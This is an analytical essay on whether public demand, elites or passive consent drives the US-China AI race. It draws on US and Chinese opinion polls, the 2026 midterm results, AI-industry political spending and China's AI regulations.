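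A treaty between the United States and China would have to restrain the two leading powers, so Reagan's treaty is a closer parallel than the IAEA. But pollsters tend to mention nuclear agreements in general, as the AI Policy Institute did, or the IAEA, as the Maryland researchers did. Respondents may therefore imagine inspections that work better than inspections of AI would.

Reagan was also a famous critic of the Soviet Union, which made it easier for conservatives to accept a treaty he signed. An AI agreement that Trump negotiated might have the same advantage. If Republicans tend to adopt his positions, their support for international standards should rise well above 49% once he endorses them.

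### What is known about Chinese opinion

No published poll appears to have asked people in China about an AI treaty, a reciprocal slowdown, a United Nations role in regulating AI, or whether the United States would keep its word. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed. Most students at two elite universities thought safe AI requires cooperation with the United States, and 77% of adults in the Chicago Council survey accepted some compromise within the United Nations on global problems in general. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese adults preferred national regulation of AI to international regulation.

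Because the Chinese government already supports global AI rules, a general survey question about them would probably get a large majority in favour and reveal little. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* notes that Xi Jinping announced an initiative on global AI governance in October 2023. It would be more informative to ask whether foreign inspectors should have access to Chinese data centres, since respondents couldn't easily infer an answer from the government's general support for global rules.

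Chinese respondents may also see a reciprocal slowdown differently from Americans. In the example above, China would be 15 points behind after two years of a shared slowdown and 20 points behind without one, so it would gain from the agreement. But someone who expects China to overtake the United States would see the same agreement as a way to keep China in second place. In the 2025 CISS survey, 79% thought American strategy aims to contain China's development, and many of them might suspect that an American proposal to slow down had the same purpose.

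## Whether public demand drives the race in the United States

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and most want safety rules even if the rules slow development. Neither majority explains why the government races, because presidents also act on their own convictions and on what companies want.

The demand explanation is that politicians race because voters want them to. The elite explanation is that politicians, investors and company heads choose to race, and voters either disagree or come to agree later. The consent explanation is that voters do not ask for a race but do not punish leaders for pursuing one. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key called this kind of consent a "permissive consensus", meaning that the public leaves its leaders free to act within wide limits.

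| Explanation | What moves first | What majorities think | What happens at elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Opinion, then policy | They accept the costs of racing | Candidates who favor restraint lose votes |
| Elite | Policy, with no earlier shift in opinion | They want something else, though party supporters may adopt their leaders' view | Money and access count for more than voters' views |
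| Consent | Either, since the two are loosely connected | They want something else but give it low priority | Candidates gain or lose little over AI |

The consent explanation is the hardest of the three to refute, because an indifferent public is compatible with almost any policy. Evidence that voters clearly reward or punish racing would refute it.

### What moved first

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. RAND quotes the plan's stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration proposed cutting regulation that slows AI companies, but also proposed research into making AI systems easier to understand and control. If public demand produced this plan, public opinion should have moved towards racing before it was published.

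Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro tested the same idea across American policy in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). They collected 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which opinion on a policy had changed significantly, and checked whether the policy then changed in the same direction. Where policy changed at all, it moved with opinion about two thirds of the time. Chance would produce a match about half the time, so the connection was real but moderate. It was stronger for large, lasting shifts in opinion and for issues people cared about. They also concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but warned against assuming that American government always responds to the public.

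The polls show no shift towards racing before July 2025. Voters wanted to slow AI down in 2023, preferred limits to rapid development in 2024, and in March 2025 backed rules that would make American companies less competitive. They chose caution by similar margins after the plan came out, although policy had changed a great deal.

The policy change also began before the plan. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed an order that made "global AI dominance" official policy. RAND surveyed its panel that spring, after both orders, and asked its leadership question only once. Its conclusion that the public and policy are "in sync" could therefore equally mean that the president had influenced public opinion.

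One series of polls did move as it would if public demand drove the race. Napolitan News Service asked about programs like ChatGPT three times, and opinion was most favorable in July 2025, the month the plan came out. But people can like ChatGPT without wanting to give up safety work to beat China. Opinion had also become less favorable by March 2026, and federal policy did not change with it.

Christopher Wlezien proposed in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) that people ask for less of a policy when the government supplies more of it. This fits what happened after the plan, when the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by five points. The rise is close to the margin of error, and security breaches and layoffs could also have caused it, but it was a move away from the president's position.

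### A voluntary accord and support for binding rules

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

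The polls include nearly the same choice. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, respondents preferred required safety review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. A Quinnipiac poll from the week before the signing found 86% support for independent standards. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll of 1,000 registered voters from the end of September, by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos also reports that Congress had passed no AI law by late October.

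The accord moved towards the majority's position in substance but not in enforcement. Its outside auditor is close to the independent check that large majorities support. Trump signed it five weeks before an election, and two weeks after refusing any slowdown. The accord could be a small response to public pressure, or a way for companies to avoid stricter rules.

Voters in electoral battlegrounds, like the wider public, favored regulating AI. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports survey results from 3,969 likely voters in eight states, most with competitive Senate races, and 2,830 in ten toss-up House districts. In both samples, 81% preferred guardrails and 6% to 8% preferred no regulation. Like the institute's other question of this type, the question included no argument against guardrails, so the true margin is smaller. Even so, a politician who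 followed public opinion on AI to win a swing seat would have had little reason to oppose rules.

The best-known study supporting the view that elites drive US policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from surveys between 1981 and 2002 and tested whether the government was more likely to adopt a change within four years if middle-income people, affluent people or major interest groups supported it. Considered alone, middle-income support predicted adoption. Once the model included all three groups, the effect of middle-income support fell almost to zero, while the other two effects remained large. Business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups.

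Gilens and Page found that middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, and Peter Enns pointed out in 2015 that average citizens therefore often get what they want even if only the affluent have influence. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the two groups agreed on about nine in ten proposals. Where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's model explains very little of the variation in outcomes and would have trouble detecting the influence of average citizens even if it were considerable.

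The income gap in opinion on AI is probably too small for rich voters' preferences to explain the race. Graduates are more likely than other Americans to call AI leadership important, but no poll covered here has found a well-off group that prefers speed to safety. Interest groups are a more likely explanation.

Gilens and Page also found that even when about 80% of the public favored a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. American institutions make it easier to block a law than to pass one, whoever wants it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* quotes the spokesman for an industry-backed group, who points out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A president can also veto it. Failing to pass a popular AI law within two years is therefore close to normal, so the lack of one is weaker evidence of elite control than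 the January 2025 orders, which Trump could have declined to sign.

Colorado, California and New York have passed their own AI laws. The same industry group wants light federal rules instead, but Congress had not passed them by the election. Opponents of regulation could stop new federal rules but could not get Congress to override the state laws.

### Whether party supporters follow their leaders

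If leaders create public support for racing, Republicans should have moved towards Trump's position and Democrats away from it. The party gap on leadership seems to fit this, but differences by age are just as large on some questions, and the pattern varies by subject.

| Question | Gap between parties | Gap between under-30s and over-65s |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew, June 2026) | 20 points, Republicans higher | 30 points, older people higher |
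| Regulation should put the public interest before innovation (Fox News, May 2026) | 6 points, Democrats higher | 22 points, older people higher |
| The United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (Fox News, May 2026) | About 20 points, Democrats higher | 5 points, older people higher |

Balara reports that 51% of all voters in the May poll favored coordination and 49% preferred to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose acting independently.

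The party gap is smallest on regulation, where Trump disagrees most clearly with most of the public. If his supporters were copying his views on AI, the gap would be largest there. It is widest on the two questions about foreign countries, a subject on which the parties differed long before anyone polled about AI. Republicans seem to apply an older view of America's place in the world to those questions, and an ordinary preference for safe products to the other questions about AI.

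Party can explain only a small part of why older Americans care more than younger ones about leading in AI. Republicans are 20 points more likely than Democrats to call leadership highly important. If the share of Republicans were 20 points higher among over-65s than among under-30s, which is probably an overestimate, party would account for 20% of 20 points, or 4 points of the 30-point age gap.

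Older people grew up during the Cold War, and in the 2024 poll on a possible AI agreement, they trusted the Chinese government far less than younger people did. That would explain why they rate leadership so highly even without Trump's influence.

But the age gap does not rule out elite cues, because not all cues are partisan. Zaller also argued that the people who follow the news most closely divide by party when leaders do, but are the most likely to support a shared message when leaders of both parties agree. Biden and Trump both presented AI as a contest with China, and older Americans follow the news more than younger ones do. So a message from both parties could explain part of the 30-point age gap. A pollster could check by comparing people of the same age who pay more or less attention to politics, but Pew's published results don't allow this.

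Political scientists have long disputed how far the public merely repeats its leaders. Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that many voters first choose a politician and then adopt that politician's policies. Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff challenged the top-down account for foreign affairs in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017). They argued that the public often disagrees with its leaders because, even if people know little about the world, they have general principles, such as how willing they are to use force, and they learn from each other as well as from politicians. In five survey experiments, learning what other ordinary people thought moved opinion at least as much as learning what political leaders thought.

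Their experiments were about foreign policy, and reading a pollster's description of public opinion isn't the same as hearing it from neighbours. Their account also allows for leaders' influence, since leaders' cues did have effects. For AI, it fits the widening of the party gap on foreign questions. It may also fit the opposition to data centres, though nobody seems to have measured how residents influenced one another. That opposition spread through towns that voted for Trump while he argued that the country needed the centres.

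### How much voters care about AI

Page and Shapiro found that policy matches opinion most closely on issues people care about, so AI's rank among voters' concerns matters to all three explanations. Pollsters have measured that rank with very different questions. Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts to name the single issue Congress should make its top priority (*Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26*, 2026). Others, including Pew, AP-NORC and Gallup, let voters rate each issue separately. Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports Pew's results, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) summarises the October polls by AP-NORC and Gallup. The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed more than 100,000 voters around election day, asked which factors were crucial, according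 to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026).

| Source | Date in 2026 | What voters could say about an issue | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | May | The single top priority for Congress | 1% | Conflict with Iran, 2% |
| Puck | July | One of the two most important issues | 4% | Crime, about 8% |
| Boston 25 News | October to 3 November | "Crucial" to their vote | About a quarter | High prices, about half |
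| Gallup, in EconoTimes | 1–19 October | Extremely important to their vote | 30% (data centres only) | Iran, 47% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | 8–12 October | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | Iran war, 64% |
| Hartig | 28 September to 4 October | Very important to their vote | 44% | Economy, 84% |

An advocate can accurately report that either 1% or 44% of voters care about AI. The row for Navigator Research shows why the 1% is misleading. Only 2% of those voters named the war with Iran, even though the United States had been fighting it since February. When people may name only one issue, prices push out nearly everything else. But AI also does poorly when people can rate as many issues as they like, coming 11th of 16 in Pew's survey.

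In Pew's survey, 54% of people who plan to vote Democratic called AI very important, compared with 34% of those supporting Republican candidates. Gallup found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did before this election (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*), which explains part of the gap.

Senior congressional staff were about right that voters rank AI low among their priorities. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April, only 6% of them thought AI or data centres would be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, against 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Members of Congress could therefore know that 80% of voters want safety rules, but work on other things because few would vote on the issue. The gap between what voters want and what Congress does could persist without anyone bribing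 or misleading members.

Poll sponsors sometimes claim that AI affects how people vote. Jones reports that the Human Artistry Campaign called AI "a vote-moving issue" based on its own survey. She sees a disconnect between voters and people in power over the race with China. Polling on preferences supports her view, but it provides little evidence about whether the issue changes votes.

### What the November midterms showed

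Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as partly a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors, and several Democrats in Congress claimed a mandate to confront the industry. About six in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, as did two thirds in NBC's exit poll.

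Most of the result had other causes, though. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall*), and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. About nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote. In Pew's survey, 44% of registered voters described their vote as one against Trump (Hartig 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). In September, only 26% of adults thought the country was heading in the right direction, according to the AP-NORC Center (2026) poll that also asked about AI.

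AI could still have tipped close races. If 5% of the quarter of voters who called it crucial switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of it, that would be 1.25% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin would move by 2.5 points. But nobody has published an estimate of how many switched.

Opinion on data centres provides a clearer test. They were a major factor for over half of voters, and big majorities opposed having one in their community, both nationally and in every battleground state for the Senate (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). Most voters who opposed them backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, even though the president wants to build more. Their votes are consistent with consent to the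 race, since they dislike part of it but still support the party running it.

Voters did resist data centres when they could vote on them directly. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes new AI regulation, reports that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and permit rules. If both counts cover the same measures, about half came from one state. Local votes may also move construction elsewhere rather than stop it. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

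Three politicians who wrote prominent state AI laws ran for the House of Representatives in 2026, and their results show no sign that voters punished them for restraining AI. If voters demanded a race, such candidates should have done badly, but two of the three won. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican incumbent after making his record on AI central to his campaign. Scott Wiener won in California. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Three candidates are too few to establish a pattern, and Rutinel might have won without mentioning AI, since Democrats did well almost everywhere in November.

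### What the AI money bought

If elites drive the race, money should help decide who sits in Congress or how members vote. Two networks spent heavily in 2026, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, funded by Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety, wants stricter rules.

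NDTV Profit reports that Public First, which favors restraint on AI, spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Those success rates mostly reflect which candidates the groups chose, because Leading the Future backed many in safe seats. The restraint side had at least as much money, which counts against the view that the industry simply outspends the public.

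The race that Bores lost is the best evidence for the power of money, but it is weak evidence because Leading the Future spent $8 million against him while Public First spent $15 million for him. His defeat still frightened people and prompted advocates of AI safety to organise. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a second planned donation of $25 million.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combines AI money with that of the cryptocurrency industry. The side these groups backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, and the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losers. That total is weak evidence about AI, because crypto groups spent $64 million of it in Ohio alone, and the AI amounts that White lists for losing candidates add up to only about $7 million. More than half of that $7 million went to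 Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Some of the rest came from Public First, which wants more regulation.

Money could still have effects that don't show up in election results. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought spending there did more to shape candidates' approach to AI policy. A committee can also influence legislators by threatening to spend, and a group that wants no new law needs to persuade only enough senators to block one. However, Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won.

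### When elites disagree

The explanation that elites drive the race works only if they share an aim, and by September 2026 they did not. The heads of three AI companies wanted a slower pace, and the president rejected that.

Individual companies and people have also taken positions that seem to conflict. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the industry to slow down, while the company's president had already given $25 million to the network that opposes strict regulation. Musk endorsed a slower pace, which the Republican president refused, and spent more than $445 million on the election, mostly to support Republicans. These positions may be consistent, since a person can want companies to slow down by agreement and still oppose state laws, and Musk has many other reasons to support Republicans. But they make it hard to say what the industry as a whole wants.

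Trump refused a request from three AI company leaders within two days, and the accord he signed that month contains no slowdown. This is evidence against the view that the companies dictate policy, but it does not rule out the influence of business interests. Boston 25 News describes the construction of AI infrastructure as the main driver of American economic growth, and investors, chip makers and builders may prefer speed even when the AI companies hesitate. Trump may also simply believe what he says about China.

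The race may also continue even if nobody at the laboratories wants it. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so each may prefer a collective slowdown but still go as fast as it can without one. The executives' requests for a slowdown fit this account. They also fit a more cynical one, in which executives risk nothing by asking because the president is sure to say no. Under either account, the government's decision matters more than the companies' wishes, because only a government can make all of them slow down.

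The September dispute also provided a rough test of whether Republicans follow Trump. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in AP-NORC's late September poll, after his refusal, as in YouGov's late July poll, so there was no sign of a large shift toward his view. But the margin of error was nearly 5 points for each group of Republicans, so the comparison could miss a shift of up to 7 points. The executives were also pushing opinion in the other direction, and Trump's view was already known before September.

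Some Republican politicians evidently noticed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Trump ally running for governor of Florida. Donalds then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose, and he won.

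## Whether public demand drives the race in China

The November midterms gave American voters a chance to reward or punish politicians over AI. Chinese citizens do not choose their national leaders in competitive elections, but their opinions could still matter. The Communist Party fears protest, collects complaints and justifies its rule partly by making the country richer and more respected. If AI is important to both goals, leaders may worry about how people would react if China fell behind.

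Outsiders also know less about how decisions are made in Beijing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that internal deliberations are closed, so scholars must infer motives from public statements and from how the government revises its rules.

### How opinion can matter without elections

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what makes Chinese officials answer citizens. They posted a request on each of 2,103 county government websites, in which a fictional man who had lost his job asked for help getting the minimum income payment. They added a sentence to some of the posts, chosen at random.

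| Extra sentence in the request | Counties | Share that replied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 519 | 32% |
| Others are in the same position, and they will work out what to do together | 525 | About 42% |
| He will have to report the problem to higher officials | 531 | About 40% |
| He is a long-standing Party member | 528 | About 36% |

Hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Threatening to complain to the officials' superiors had a similar effect. Claims of party loyalty had no statistically significant effect. County officials therefore seem to respond more to the risk of unrest and pressure from their superiors than to loyal supporters.

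County staff also typically send the executive and the Party secretary regular summaries of what people post on these websites. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. This approach lets leaders read about discontent while making it harder for people to organise.

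Replying to a request about a welfare payment is a much smaller step than changing national strategy, and county governments don't decide how fast China develops AI. But national policy can change after protests. In late November 2022 people in several cities demonstrated against the strict COVID-19 controls, and on 7 December the government dropped most of them. The virus was already spreading and the controls were hurting the economy, so the protests were probably one cause among several. There is no sign of comparable protests in China for faster or slower AI development.

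### The case that nationalism pushes Beijing to compete

Chinese leaders often say that public feeling limits what they can concede to foreign governments. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss checked whether the public is that hawkish, meaning in favor of tough and, if necessary, military policies. *How hawkish is the Chinese public?* (Kelley 2019) describes the five surveys she used, conducted between 1998 and 2016. Two Peking University surveys covered nearly 2,600 urban adults and 358 members of the elite, a survey on maritime disputes covered 1,413 urban residents, and another survey covered 5,445 internet users. The fifth was a survey of Beijing residents that researchers had repeated 11 times.

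Majorities in China supported higher defence spending, greater reliance on the military, and sending troops to retake disputed islands. Internet users and elites, whose opinions officials are most likely to notice, were even more hawkish.

Younger people were also more hawkish than older ones, although ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* reports that young Chinese are becoming less nationalistic. Weiss notes that the young may prefer tougher policies without being more nationalist in how they see themselves.

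A hawkish public could punish a leader who makes threats and then backs down. Political scientists call the lost approval an audience cost. In survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that empty threats and commitments led to substantial disapproval, because people worried about China's international reputation. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, by Weiss and Allan Dafoe, reports a similar cost in two experiments on territorial disputes, in which respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force.

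American actions can also lower approval directly. *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss, 2016) describes surveys of internet users that Weiss and Dafoe happened to be running when American naval patrols took place in October 2015 and January 2016. Approval of the Chinese government dipped after each patrol. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that leaders who draw attention to a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act.

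The argument applies fairly easily to AI. American limits on selling advanced chips to China are a provocation that Chinese leaders publicly denounce, so people may expect a strong response, and building better Chinese chips and AI systems is an obvious one. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, found in survey experiments that American trade barriers reduced Chinese support for trade and had a similar effect on support for technological cooperation. The Chinese government also has a public target it could miss, since it promised in a 2017 plan to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

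But the hawkish majorities Weiss found come from questions that mostly leave out the downsides of hawkish policies. She told Kelley that support for sending troops would drop by 20 percent if the question made clear that a fight would follow. Chinese support for military spending also falls when people must weigh it against other domestic spending. American surveys show the same difference between leadership and trade-off questions. The Chinese surveys also stop in 2016, and opinion about islands is a poor guide to opinion about AI, because people can't see a loss of ground in AI on a map as they can a loss of territory.

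### The case that the state sets the direction

Chinese leaders treated technology as a source of national power long before anyone polled the public about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank, traces this to Mao Zedong, who had dismissed the idea that weapons decide wars until the United States threatened to attack China. The Soviet Union later cut off supplies of key weapons and systems, which strengthened the case for self-reliance. In both cases, a small leadership set policy under military pressure.

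China's 2017 AI plan also looks state-driven, and Lawfare argues that AI in China is primarily a state-led initiative. The best argument that the public played a role is the reaction to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. The investor Kai-Fu Lee writes in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China watched, and he compares the effect to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. But when AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before the government published its plan, the authorities reportedly barred live coverage. They would have had little reason to do this if they were responding to public demand.

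No published series of polls shows what Chinese people thought about AI rivalry before 2017, so nobody can check whether today's enthusiasm came before or after the government's 2017 AI development plan. If it came after, the plan may have partly caused it.

The state has well-developed ways of shaping opinion. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes "public opinion channeling", a policy that President Hu Jintao introduced in 2008. Officials loosen or tighten censorship and use state media to direct public feeling toward some subjects and away from others.

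Two crises on the border with India show how much control the Chinese government has over the publicity a dispute receives. In 2017, during a 72-day standoff, it issued more than 20 official statements and warned that the public was losing patience. In 2020, dozens of soldiers died in clashes on the same border, and the government kept publicity to a minimum. If public anger had been driving policy, the government would be expected to say more about the deadlier crisis.

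Officials can also calm people before a compromise. *The Dog That Barks* (University of Notre Dame, 2018) describes Frances Yaping Wang's research on 19 diplomatic crises over territory. Wang argues that Beijing sometimes runs a fierce media campaign to satisfy a militant public and make room for a moderate policy. Her main case is the 2016 ruling in which an international tribunal rejected China's claims in the South China Sea. Police stood outside the Philippine embassy in Beijing that week, and Weiss reported that no protests had taken place.

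That case also shows a government acting against majority opinion in a survey. Most of the internet users Weiss and Dafoe surveyed supported international arbitration of China's territorial disputes, but the government refused to accept the tribunal's authority. The users' support was probably shallow, since about 60% expected China to win at least partly and only 20% expected it to lose.

Official messages don't always change public opinion. *Framing Foreign Aid* showed 2,959 Chinese respondents the arguments that state media use to justify aid to other countries, and found no average effect on support. But support was already high, which left little room for the arguments to raise it.

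Beijing also has a reason to exaggerate public pressure, because a government that seems unable to compromise may get better terms. *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026) argues that a wave of online nationalism helped China take control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012. The people posting were sincerely angry, but their anger was useful to the government, and censors could have stopped the posts. When Chinese officials say that their people will not accept second place in AI, foreign negotiators should not take that as evidence of what the people want.

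### Whether a leader could back down

The two cases differ most on what would happen if Beijing chose to compete less. In 2015, Quek and Johnston ran a survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan (*Can China Back Down?*, 2018). They measured how many people approved of a leader who made concessions, then tested five ways of presenting the decision.

Four of the five approaches raised approval: promising economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, pointing out how a conflict would harm the country's development, and accepting mediation by the United Nations. The fifth, giving way to American military threats, lowered approval, most of all among nationalists and hawks.

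Weiss and Dafoe also found in experiments that people approved of vague threats even when the government didn't act on them, and approved more of restraint when the government presented it as a step toward future success. So leaders who want to hold back can do so without losing much public approval, provided they haven't made an explicit threat.

If this holds for AI, the Chinese leadership might lose little public support by slowing down under an agreement with equal terms, perhaps through the United Nations, but much more if the slowdown looked like surrender to American chip controls. American pressure may therefore make it harder for Beijing to slow down even if the public doesn't want to race. But Quek and Johnston's scenario involved an imminent war, which gives people a strong reason to value compromise. Nobody has told Chinese respondents that their government had agreed to slow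 AI development and asked what they thought of it.

All these experiments measure approval of the government, which Chinese respondents may overstate, as the list experiments suggest. If people in every group overstate it by the same amount, the differences between groups are still accurate. If the people who hide their views out of fear are mainly those who have just become critical, backing down reduces approval more than the experiments show.

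### Public complaints and AI rules

Public complaints are easier to link to China's rules for AI products than to its race against the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and chatbots as among the earliest and most detailed in the world. Two of these three sets of rules followed a public outcry.

| Rules | Complaint beforehand | What the rules do about it |
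|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, in force March 2022 | A 2020 article in the magazine *Renwu* on delivery riders whom apps pushed to ride dangerously fast; anger at apps that charged loyal customers more | Platforms must protect riders' pay and rest and may not set unfair prices |
| Synthetic images, video and voices, in force January 2023 | A 2019 backlash against the face-swapping app Zao, which claimed broad rights over users' pictures | Companies must label fakes and tell users to get consent from the person shown |
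| Chatbots and other generative AI, in force August 2023 | No comparable outcry; the draft came five months after ChatGPT | Companies must control content and respect privacy |

Public outcry may not have caused the rules that followed it. More than three years passed between the backlash against Zao and the final rules on synthetic media. The Party also had its own reasons to regulate algorithms, since they determine which news people see, and the 2022 rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream" values. Censors let the *Renwu* article spread, so the complaints that become famous may be the ones officials were already willing to act on. Still, the clauses on riders and prices closely match the complaints, and regulators probably wouldn't have written them if nobody had objected.

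None of the three sets of rules limits how powerful an AI system may become. The chatbot rules exempt organisations that develop systems but don't offer them to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a frontier model without falling under them. They also encourage domestic innovation in algorithms and chips, which helps China compete. Between the draft of April 2023 and the final version in July, regulators softened several duties that companies and legal scholars had criticised. The visible pressure on the question closest to the race therefore came from industry and experts, and it favored development.

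### The experiments that mention AI

*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports an experiment in which researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users in China of either the competition with the United States in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, and the researchers think nationalism is the likely reason.

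This experiment is the best evidence that rivalry can lead Chinese people to make a sacrifice for the sake of AI, since companies use personal data to build it. But giving up some privacy is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up safety, and respondents did so after a researcher reminded them of the race. Their cooperation fits the consent explanation at least as well as the demand explanation.

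In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) argues that the same nationalist feeling can make people reject AI they think is foreign and support AI they think is domestic, and tests this with social media data and experiments. If Cheng is right, a Chinese respondent's enthusiasm for AI may be enthusiasm for Chinese AI rather than AI in general, and a survey that doesn't mention a country won't distinguish the two.

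In a study of seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not predict support for regulating AI, while seeing AI as risky did. This is mild evidence against the idea that people simply adopt their government's line. However, the study pooled the countries, so the pattern could be different in China.

### What Chinese scholars and officials say

Statements by Chinese policy experts are evidence of what elites think, or of what they want foreigners to hear. Xiao Qian works at CISS, the Tsinghua University centre that ran the 2025 survey of threats to China. Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), which predates President Trump's visit to China that year, attributes the language of "winning the AI race" to Washington and calls for expert dialogue and better communication about AI incidents. Xiao also concedes that "No major power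 wants to fall behind."

Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, goes further and warns that a race prioritizes speed and leads both sides to share less about safety. But Xiao's proposals are modest and include technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises on AI failures. Neither essay asks China to slow down, and Xiao says cooperation does not require abandoning competition.

Xiao also argues that the race framing is reshaping how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries see the relationship. If so, public opinion follows the language of elites. This is the judgment of one scholar, at a university close to the government.

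Senior officials combine speed and safety in much the same way. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang presented safety as a means to speed when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work.

### Consent more than demand

The present evidence suggests that the Chinese state chose to compete in AI and that the public goes along with it, many people gladly. The state had this ambition before anyone polled the public about it, it has extensive control over publicity, and the AI rules that seem to respond partly to public complaints concern delivery riders, pricing and facial recognition. Public opinion may still matter, because a Chinese leader who gave in to American pressure on AI might well suffer politically, and anticipating this could keep Beijing in the race even if nobody had demanded it.

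The conclusion is tentative because every experiment on backing down concerns territory or military conflict, and the one on AI rivalry measures willingness to share data. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue, 2021) concludes from three studies that the state can mobilise nationalism behind hawkish policies when conditions suit it, but that blind patriotism and passive loyalty do not fully explain how citizens respond. The same could be true of AI, and the Chinese public might object to a race whose harms it could see. Rising unemployment from AI would be the most likely test, because it would bring national standing into conflict with growth, the two things on which the Party bases its claim to rule.
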